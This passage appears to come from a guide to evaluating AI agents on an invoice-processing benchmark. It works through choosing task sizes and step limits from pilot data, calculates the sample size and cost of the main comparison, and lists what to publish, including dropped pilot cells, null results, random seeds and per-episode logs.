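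The evaluator applies the rules from the start of this section and drops all three cells with 4 invoices, because the middling and strong agents are at the ceiling. The evaluator also drops the cells with 16 invoices and the cell with 8 invoices and 40 steps, because too many episodes hit the step limit. That leaves 8 invoices with a limit of 80 or 160 steps.

The evaluator chooses the 160-step limit, even though the scores are almost the same at both limits, because the pilot did not include the new module, which might make the agent take more steps. The higher limit also adds steps only in the episodes that need them. The evaluator can still get the 80-step scores from the logs and report them as a secondary result.

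The middling model solved 60% of the pilot tasks with 8 invoices. Detecting an improvement to 75% takes

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15² ≈ 149

episodes per agent. But 12 successes out of 20 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could easily be 45% or 75%. Whatever the starting rate, the formula never asks for more than 171 episodes to detect a 15-point improvement, so the evaluator plans 175.

The final plan is to generate 175 new tasks with 8 invoices each and run the middling model on every task once with the module and once without it. At $0.65 per episode, this costs about $230. The main result will be the difference in success rates between the two conditions over all 350 episodes, counting unfinished episodes as failures and excluding the pilot episodes. The evaluator sends the dated plan to a colleague outside the project before anyone runs the module on a task of this kind.

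### What to publish

Most of the following already exists by the end of an evaluation and costs little to release:

- the results of every pilot cell, including those that the evaluator dropped, and the rules for dropping them;
- the plan for the main comparison, the date on which it became final, and any later departures from it;
- the sample-size calculation, with the smallest difference that the evaluator wanted to detect;
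- the number of different tasks and the number of attempts at each, with the random seeds;
- for each agent, the share of episodes that ended at the limit and the share lost to technical failures;
- a list of all the versions of the benchmark and of the promoted system, showing which results came from which;
- the results of every planned comparison, including those that found no difference;
- who built the benchmark, who built each agent, and who paid for the work;
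- a single file with one row per episode, giving the task, model, harness, outcome and date, much as Ndzomga recommends, so that others can choose tasks for the next evaluation without starting from nothing.
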